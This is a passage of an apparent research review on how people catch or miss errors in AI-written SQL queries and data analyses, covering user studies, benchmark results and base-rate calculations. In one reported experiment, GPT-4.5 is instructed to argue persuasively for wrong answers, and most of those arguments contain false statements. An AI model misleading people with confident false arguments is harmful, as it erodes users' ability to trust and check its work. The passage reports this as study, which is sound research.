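STEPS produced much better results than DIY and MISP, the chatbot from the previous study. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, 24 people had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. Ten had never used SQL. With STEPS, people completed an average of 6.7 tasks, compared with 5.4 for DIY and 3.0 for MISP, and a larger share of the completed tasks were correct. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, report similar figures from a 30-person study of SQLucid:

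| Tool | Correct in the STEPS study | Correct in the SQLucid study |
|---|---|---|
| STEPS or SQLucid | 86% | 85% |
| DIY | 68% | 67% |
| MISP | 57% | 56% |

These gains may not be due to the explanations alone, because STEPS and SQLucid also let people correct the query by editing its explanation. If a step reads "Sort the records based on price" and the user changes "price" to "rating", the system changes only that clause. Nobody in the STEPS study could edit the SQL directly, so people using MISP had to answer the chatbot's questions and hope that the new query was right. A MISP user could find an error as quickly as a STEPS user and still submit a wrong query.

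Tian and colleagues attribute their results largely to this way of making corrections. Seventeen of the 24 participants strongly agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the SQL, so the explanations may well have contributed too. Separating the two effects would require testing a version of STEPS with the same editing tools but no explanations, or one with the same explanations but no editing.

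SQLucid adds highlighting and intermediate tables to the editable explanations, so its effect is even harder to attribute to the prose. A second, smaller study found that each of its main features improved usability. But SQLucid's accuracy was almost the same as that of STEPS, which had neither addition, and the two rival tools also scored about the same in the SQLucid and STEPS studies. This comparison is not fair, because the studies involved different people and may have used tasks of different difficulty. Still, the similar scores make SQLucid's high accuracy weak evidence that its additions improve accuracy.

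People who used SQLucid were also more confident, averaging 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for DIY and 3.8 for MISP. Some of that added confidence was justified, since they were right more often. These averages don't show whether people were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, which would be more useful to a manager deciding which figures to question.

A simulation gives a rough idea of what STEPS could achieve if its users never missed an error. Tian and colleagues wrote a program that compared every clause with the correct query and edited the explanation wherever they differed. It corrected or confirmed 97.9% of the queries in a standard test set. People who did not know the correct query reached 86% on a different selection of tasks. Some of that gap probably comes from errors they did not notice, but they also had to phrase the original question and work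 under a time limit.

### Checking SQL compared with writing it

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested whether people do better by checking AI-written SQL or by writing it themselves. They recruited 20 people who knew SQL and gave each 12 questions about books, countries or American legislators. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the query and the user could read, edit and run it. The other ten wrote their own SQL in an ordinary editor. Both groups had hints about which columns to use.

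People with the AI tool were 31% faster per question but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who wrote their own SQL. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = .08), with a 95% confidence interval from 39 points lower to 2 points higher with the tool. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

The kinds of wrong answer matter as much as the total. Each group submitted 120 answers:

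| Result | AI tool | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, but ran normally and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Error message or empty result | 16 | 14 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but hard to classify | 4 | 2 |

The AI group gave 22 more wrong answers than the group that wrote SQL by hand, but only eight of the extra ones were plausible results from a query that ran normally. Another ten were missing answers, because the tool repeatedly timed out for one participant. Without that person, the AI group's accuracy rises to 50%. People who wrote SQL by hand also made many of these silent errors, so returning to hand-written queries would not eliminate them.

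If we leave out the failures that anyone would notice and count only answers that were either correct or plausibly wrong, 38% of the AI group's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the other group's. With only ten people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance too. But this comparison is the closest to what a manager would face, since managers rarely see the queries that crash.

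One of the silent errors came from a task that asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Describing the result as the number of "authors named Adam" would have hidden the mistake, but describing it as the number of "names containing the letters Adam" might have made someone think of the surname Adams. The experiment did not vary the narration, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed.

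Ipeirotis and Zheng also studied recordings of 11 participants who talked while they worked. They counted positive remarks, such as "okay, looks good", and compared them with whether the tasks were done correctly. With the AI tool, people got 57% of tasks right when they made a positive remark and 38% when they did not. That gap is fairly large, but it comes from only four people and could be due to chance (p = .43). Among people who wrote their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. A positive remark could also refer to any step of the task, not just the final answer.

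Expressions of confusion may have been a better guide to whether people got a task right. In the AI group, people got 31% of tasks right when they sounded confused and 67% when they did not. The other group showed a similar gap, at 57% and 88%. Difficult tasks probably caused both the confusion and the mistakes. A manager could still ask an analyst whether anything about a query was puzzling, instead of whether the answer looked right.

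These participants could read the SQL and checked the database's tables and columns on nearly every task, but they still submitted many wrong answers. Ipeirotis and Zheng point out that people who cannot read SQL would lack even this check. Payment may also have contributed, because everyone earned $100 regardless of accuracy, and accepting a finished query takes less effort than completing a half-written one.

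### Asking for help with a query known to be wrong

In the studies so far, people judged or repaired AI output. People can also ask an assistant to explain a query that someone else wrote, and newer models are good at this. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people, half of whom had less than a year's experience with SQL, up to four difficult queries that contained errors. Participants had 20 minutes per query and could use a search engine for all of them, but could use ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) for only three.

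| | ChatGPT and search | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished correctly | 23 | 1 |
| Correct answers to questions about the query | 14 of 24 | 3 of 4 |

People finished far more repairs with ChatGPT, but Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because each person attempted only one query without it. Nine of the 32 repairs finished with ChatGPT were wrong, though the people who submitted them presumably thought they were right. Some of the wrong repairs were people's own work, so nine in 32 is not the rate at which people accepted wrong repairs from ChatGPT.

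GPT-5.4 did better by itself. When the researchers gave it the faulty queries and asked it to debug them, it corrected them 90% to 100% of the time. Many participants did not want it to do the whole job, so this difference does not by itself show that they got in its way. Only about a quarter of their 136 prompts asked ChatGPT to find the error, fix it or take over some other part of the work. Most often, they asked for help understanding the query. One participant asked what a query did and told ChatGPT not to change anything.

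People also gave ChatGPT little context. Of the 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, 33 came without the task's requirements or any description of the tables. Without the requirements, a model can describe what a query does, but the user has to check whether that is what was wanted.

Leaving out the requirements can be a sensible precaution, though. One advanced participant did so deliberately, worried that the requirements might influence how ChatGPT interpreted the query. A model given the intended result may describe that result instead of what the code does, as the narration of a wrong analysis often does. Someone checking an AI-written query could likewise give the SQL to a second assistant without the original question, then compare its description with what they had asked for. The experiment did not test whether this catches more errors.

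Participants' sense of understanding seems to have been a poor guide to whether they understood the queries. When they used ChatGPT, ten of their 24 answers to comprehension questions about how the queries worked were wrong. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they gave median ratings of 5 out of 7 for how well they had understood ChatGPT's responses, not the queries themselves, and 6 for trust.

Thirteen of the 16 participants went through a proposed repair clause by clause, and 13 ran it to see whether the output looked right. A few compared individual rows with the requirements, and one asked ChatGPT to invent test cases that would expose a wrong query. But participants spent a median of only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair, compared with 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the faulty query. In eight attempts, ChatGPT supplied a repair before the participant had tried one, so the participant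 started by evaluating ChatGPT's work.

### Planting errors on purpose

None of these experiments kept the analysis fixed and varied only the narration. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose part of such a test. They would give people queries that run normally but return the wrong result because of planted errors, and measure how many of these errors people catch before accepting the answer. They also suggest comparing people who can see the SQL with people who cannot.

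Researchers could isolate the effect of prose by showing different groups the same figures with no narration, with a sentence that restates the question, or with an accurate description of the query. Another group could see the description and the intermediate tables, as in SQLucid. Some of the analyses would have to be correct. Otherwise, as in the experiment by Ning and colleagues, researchers could not tell whether people had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of every analysis.

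It would also have to be larger than most of the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the false acceptance rate from F₁ to F₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)²

judgements of wrong analyses. A rise from 40% to 52% would take about 270 in each group. A rise of 6.7 points, the average in the trivia experiment, would take about 850, or 107 people judging eight wrong analyses each. The true number would be higher because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, although showing everyone every kind of narration would bring it down. In the study by Gu and colleagues, participants made 39 checks of wrong analyses in total.

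## How far do results from quizzes and screening tasks apply to data analysis?

Real data analysis differs from quiz questions, exam problems and screening decisions in some ways that would make people accept wrong analyses more often, however the prose was written, and in others that would change how much the prose matters.

| In real data analysis | Wrong analyses accepted | Added effect of good prose |
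|---|---|---|
| Readers rarely learn that an answer was wrong | More | Lasts longer, because nothing corrects it |
| Most answers to routine questions are right | More | Smaller, because readers already accept most answers |
| The narration of a wrong analysis may contain nothing false | More | Larger |
| Readers can open the code and data | Fewer, if they do | Smaller |
| Readers know the business | Fewer, if the figure looks odd | Could go either way |
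| A wrong figure can be expensive | Fewer, if the reader bears the cost | Smaller |
| Time is short | More | Larger |
| The prose reaches people who see nothing else | More | Larger |

Most of these directions are inferences, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### How often current systems are wrong

In most of the experiments on AI explanations, the AI was wrong between a fifth and half of the time. Some data-analysis systems are wrong much less often. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude model answers the company's own business questions with about 95% accuracy. This took a lot of preparation. The data team maintains a small set of approved tables and definitions, and Claude follows written guides on which ones to use. Without the guides, Claude never got more than 21% of the team's test questions right. When the guides went out of date, accuracy fell from about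 95% to about 65% in a month. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also warns that such tests do not measure how well the live system performs.

Other tests are harder. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies whose tables, memos and definitions change over time. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) uses data spread across several databases, with deliberately inconsistent names and numbers. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on financial spreadsheets, and *EntSQL* (2026) tests them on business questions that depend on long company documents. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) gives results for BEAVER, a test built on enterprise databases.

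| Test | Best result reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's business questions, with guides | about 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated companies | up to 94% of runs |
| *MBABench-2.0*, harder spreadsheets | 59% |
| Ma and colleagues, messy databases | 57% |
| *EntSQL*, long company documents | 15.9% |
| BEAVER, without hints | 10.8% |

Some of these figures are for models that are no longer the newest. For example, the BEAVER result is for GPT-5.2, and one of the agents Ma and colleagues tested ran GPT-5.5.

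Faulty answer keys add uncertainty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit of two widely used tests, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. Ma and colleagues cite error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% for them, respectively. Graders using a faulty key can reject correct queries or accept incorrect ones. The 12 tasks that Ipeirotis and Zheng gave their participants came from another part of BIRD, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been correct.

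An error rate of one half therefore overstates how often the assistant is wrong on routine questions about well-prepared company data, but not on difficult questions about messy data. If the assistant answers 19 of a manager's 20 routine questions correctly, the manager may trust it just as much on a harder question, where its chance of being right is closer to one half.

### A thousand analyses with fifty mistakes

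Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 analyses and 50 are wrong, which is about the rate Anthropic reports. The exam study by Palod and colleagues, in which half the answers were wrong, gives acceptance rates with and without an argument for the answer. Applied to the 1,000 analyses, they give:

| | Answer only | Answer and argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses accepted, out of 50 | 27 | 29 |
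| Right analyses rejected, out of 950 | 371 | 238 |

The explanation lets through about two more wrong analyses and saves about 133 needless rejections. (The paper gives two slightly different sets of acceptance rates for right answers. The table uses 60.9% and 75.0%. With 60.4% and 74.0%, needless rejections would fall from 376 to 247.)

The sample is too small for this difference to be reliable. If we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% interval runs from about five fewer to nine more for wrong analyses, and from about 10 fewer to 260 fewer for needless rejections.

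The calculation is still useful for showing how the balance depends on the error rate. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong analysis and C the cost of needlessly checking a right one. If ΔH and ΔF are the increases in acceptance of right and wrong analyses, and q is the share of analyses that are right, the explanation is worth having when

L / C < qΔH / [(1 − q)ΔF]

The right-hand side is about 3.7 when half the analyses are wrong, as in the exam study, and about 70 when 5% are wrong. At the 5% rate, if a needless check takes an analyst 15 minutes, the explanation is worth having unless each extra wrong analysis accepted does more than about 18 hours' worth of damage. Many wrong figures would do less damage than that, but one that sets a budget or a price could easily do more. If the true rise in false acceptance were at the top of its interval, the right-hand side would be about 15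 rather than 70, and the limit would fall from 18 hours' worth of damage to under four.

The averages from the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues give a threshold in between. Acceptance rose by 6.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 8.8 for right ones. With the same increases, people would accept about three more wrong analyses and reject 84 fewer right ones. The explanation would be worth having if accepting a wrong analysis did less than about 25 times as much harm as needlessly checking a right one.

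People probably wouldn't treat an assistant that is right 95% of the time like one that is right half the time, though all of this assumes they would. A manager who rejected more than a third of the analyses from the more accurate assistant would soon stop using it.

### Rare mistakes

Research on visual search suggests that people miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

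Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted breast X-rays into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and later had radiologists read the same X-rays in a set where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the normal workload and 12% in the later set.

Some misses, however, are hasty responses rather than failures to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared in a simple search when people could correct their last response, which suggests that many had answered "no" too quickly. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the tendency remained in a harder search through images of luggage, even when people could correct their responses.

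Wolfe and colleagues (2007) attribute the effect to a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. Some of that change is reasonable. In the signal detection model, a reader who wants to keep total losses as low as possible should set the criterion at

c = −ln[(q / (1 − q)) × (C / L)] / d′

A reader with a d′ of 2 is far better at judging analyses than the participants in the AI experiments. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and half the analyses are wrong, this reader should still accept 16% of the wrong ones. If only 5% are wrong, the figure rises to 68%. If 5% are wrong but accepting a wrong analysis is ten times as bad as a needless check, it is 25%. So a high false acceptance rate does not by itself show that readers are careless, but it may show that they have misjudged the stakes.

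Reading a paragraph is different from scanning an X-ray, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The direction probably does, and it limits how much better prose can raise acceptance of wrong analyses. If readers with the exam participants' sensitivity accepted 95% of right analyses, they would also accept around 90% of wrong ones. That is about 45 of the 50 wrong analyses, so better prose could lead them to accept only about five more.

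Wolfe and colleagues found that short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback let people keep a better criterion for reporting targets afterwards, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A company could similarly give staff occasional practice with analyses it knows to be wrong, then tell them what they missed.

### Learning when to distrust the assistant

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they may need someone to tell them when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

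The third experiment, with 420 students, comes closest to the problem of silent errors. For the first four questions, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations with the assistant, this is how often it changed their minds:

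| The assistant's first four answers | Students told the right answer each time | Students told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right (48% versus 38%), though the difference could easily be chance (p = .351). In an earlier experiment with questions people were unsure about, the assistant persuaded about 89% of those who got no feedback, whatever its record. A manager who doesn't know what last month's average should be is probably closer to the people in that experiment.

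Students who got no feedback could partly tell when the assistant was wrong. On the first four questions, when it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not carry this ability over to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

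In the fourth experiment, people changed their minds 83% of the time on the first question where GPT-5's answer differed from theirs. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

Users rarely get that evidence when errors are silent. An assistant that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors go unnoticed, will seem to have an almost perfect record. This is worrying because, in the table, students who had seen four confirmed right answers followed the assistant into a mistake 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had seen the same answers without confirmation. The researchers had not planned that comparison, though, and in their other tests a good record did not clearly raise trust above its starting level.

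Companies do get some feedback. Anthropic's data team records thumbs-down reactions and scans chat channels for phrases such as "that's the wrong table". These signals help the team correct its guides, but only when a user notices the mistake. Anthropic says it has no robust solution for wrong but plausible answers that people use "without objection".

The experiments by Jones and colleagues may overstate how persuasive an ordinary assistant is, because the model's task was to persuade participants, who earned nothing for being right. Feedback outside the experiments is rarely as quick or clear, which would make it harder to learn from.

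### What a reader could notice

In that study, 94% of the conversations in which the model argued for a wrong answer contained a false statement, compared with 7% when it argued for a right one. People could therefore catch many of the wrong arguments by spotting a false statement. The narration of a wrong analysis, like the shop's, may contain no false statements, so being good at spotting them would help a reader less.

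Unlike most quiz participants, analysts can open the code and data behind an AI's answer, which should help with some errors more than others. In *MBABench-2.0*, 85% of the wrong spreadsheets from the strongest group of agents came from misreading or poor professional judgement, and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the model. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. In *Fail Loudly*, automatic checks cut errors in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered analyses, but errors in choosing what to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. As systems improve, more of the remaining mistakes may come from code that does exactly what the narration describes, when the narration describes the wrong analysis.

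Zhang and colleagues simulated a coffee shop that starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day of a 14-day period and, from the tenth day, records free staff drinks as sales of $0. A count of oat-milk orders over the fortnight would leave out the first two days, and an average sale price could include the free drinks, yet the code for both might look fine. To spot either problem, a reader would need to remember the change or find the memo about it.

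Knowing the business therefore matters a great deal, but it does not always protect people. Across the four experiments, people who had the right answer were harder to talk out of it when they were more confident. Wrong arguments succeeded an estimated 82% of the time with people who were 50% confident, and 60% of the time with people who were 90% confident. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting wrong arguments.

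Prose can also have a larger effect on people who already know the answer, because there is more for it to change. In the third experiment, some students saw only a message stating the assistant's answer. The message changed the minds of 17%, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This gap is much larger than in any of the comparisons of acceptance with and without an explanation, although a conversation can also respond to a reader's doubts, unlike a paragraph under a chart.

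### Stakes and time pressure

Larger stakes should make people check more, as a bigger bonus seemed to do in the maze experiments. But people at work also have less time. Checking a query is harder to justify when it means missing a deadline, and a reassuring paragraph gives a busy reader a reason to skip the check. The closest evidence for this is indirect. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, a ten-second wait helped, which suggests that haste contributes to the problem.

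Speed also affects how companies build their assistants. Anthropic found that when Claude challenged its own answers before giving them, its accuracy on the company's tests rose by 6%, but each answer took 72% longer.

### Prose that travels alone

In the experiments, the person who read the explanation also made the decision, but at work people often paste an answer into a message or slide for someone else. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, describe how Anthropic's staff ask Claude questions in a workplace chat service. Someone reading the reply may see only one or two figures, without the trend lines and related numbers that a dashboard would show. Peng and Zhao write that readers who don't look at that data regularly are likely to accept a confidently wrong answer. This is the judgement of two people who run such a system, not an experimental result.

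Public channels can help, because a colleague who knows the data may see the answer and correct it. Anthropic also adds a note to each answer with the data's source, how recent it is and who is responsible for it, and requires a person to approve anything going to the company's leaders.

People who receive a figure second-hand may assume that the sender has checked it. At the rates from the exam study, a first reader who saw the 1,000 analyses with explanations would accept about 712 right ones and 29 wrong ones. If they passed on everything they accepted, 3.9% of what the next reader received would be wrong, compared with 5% of what the assistant produced. The first reader's check would therefore reduce the share of wrong analyses by only about a fifth.
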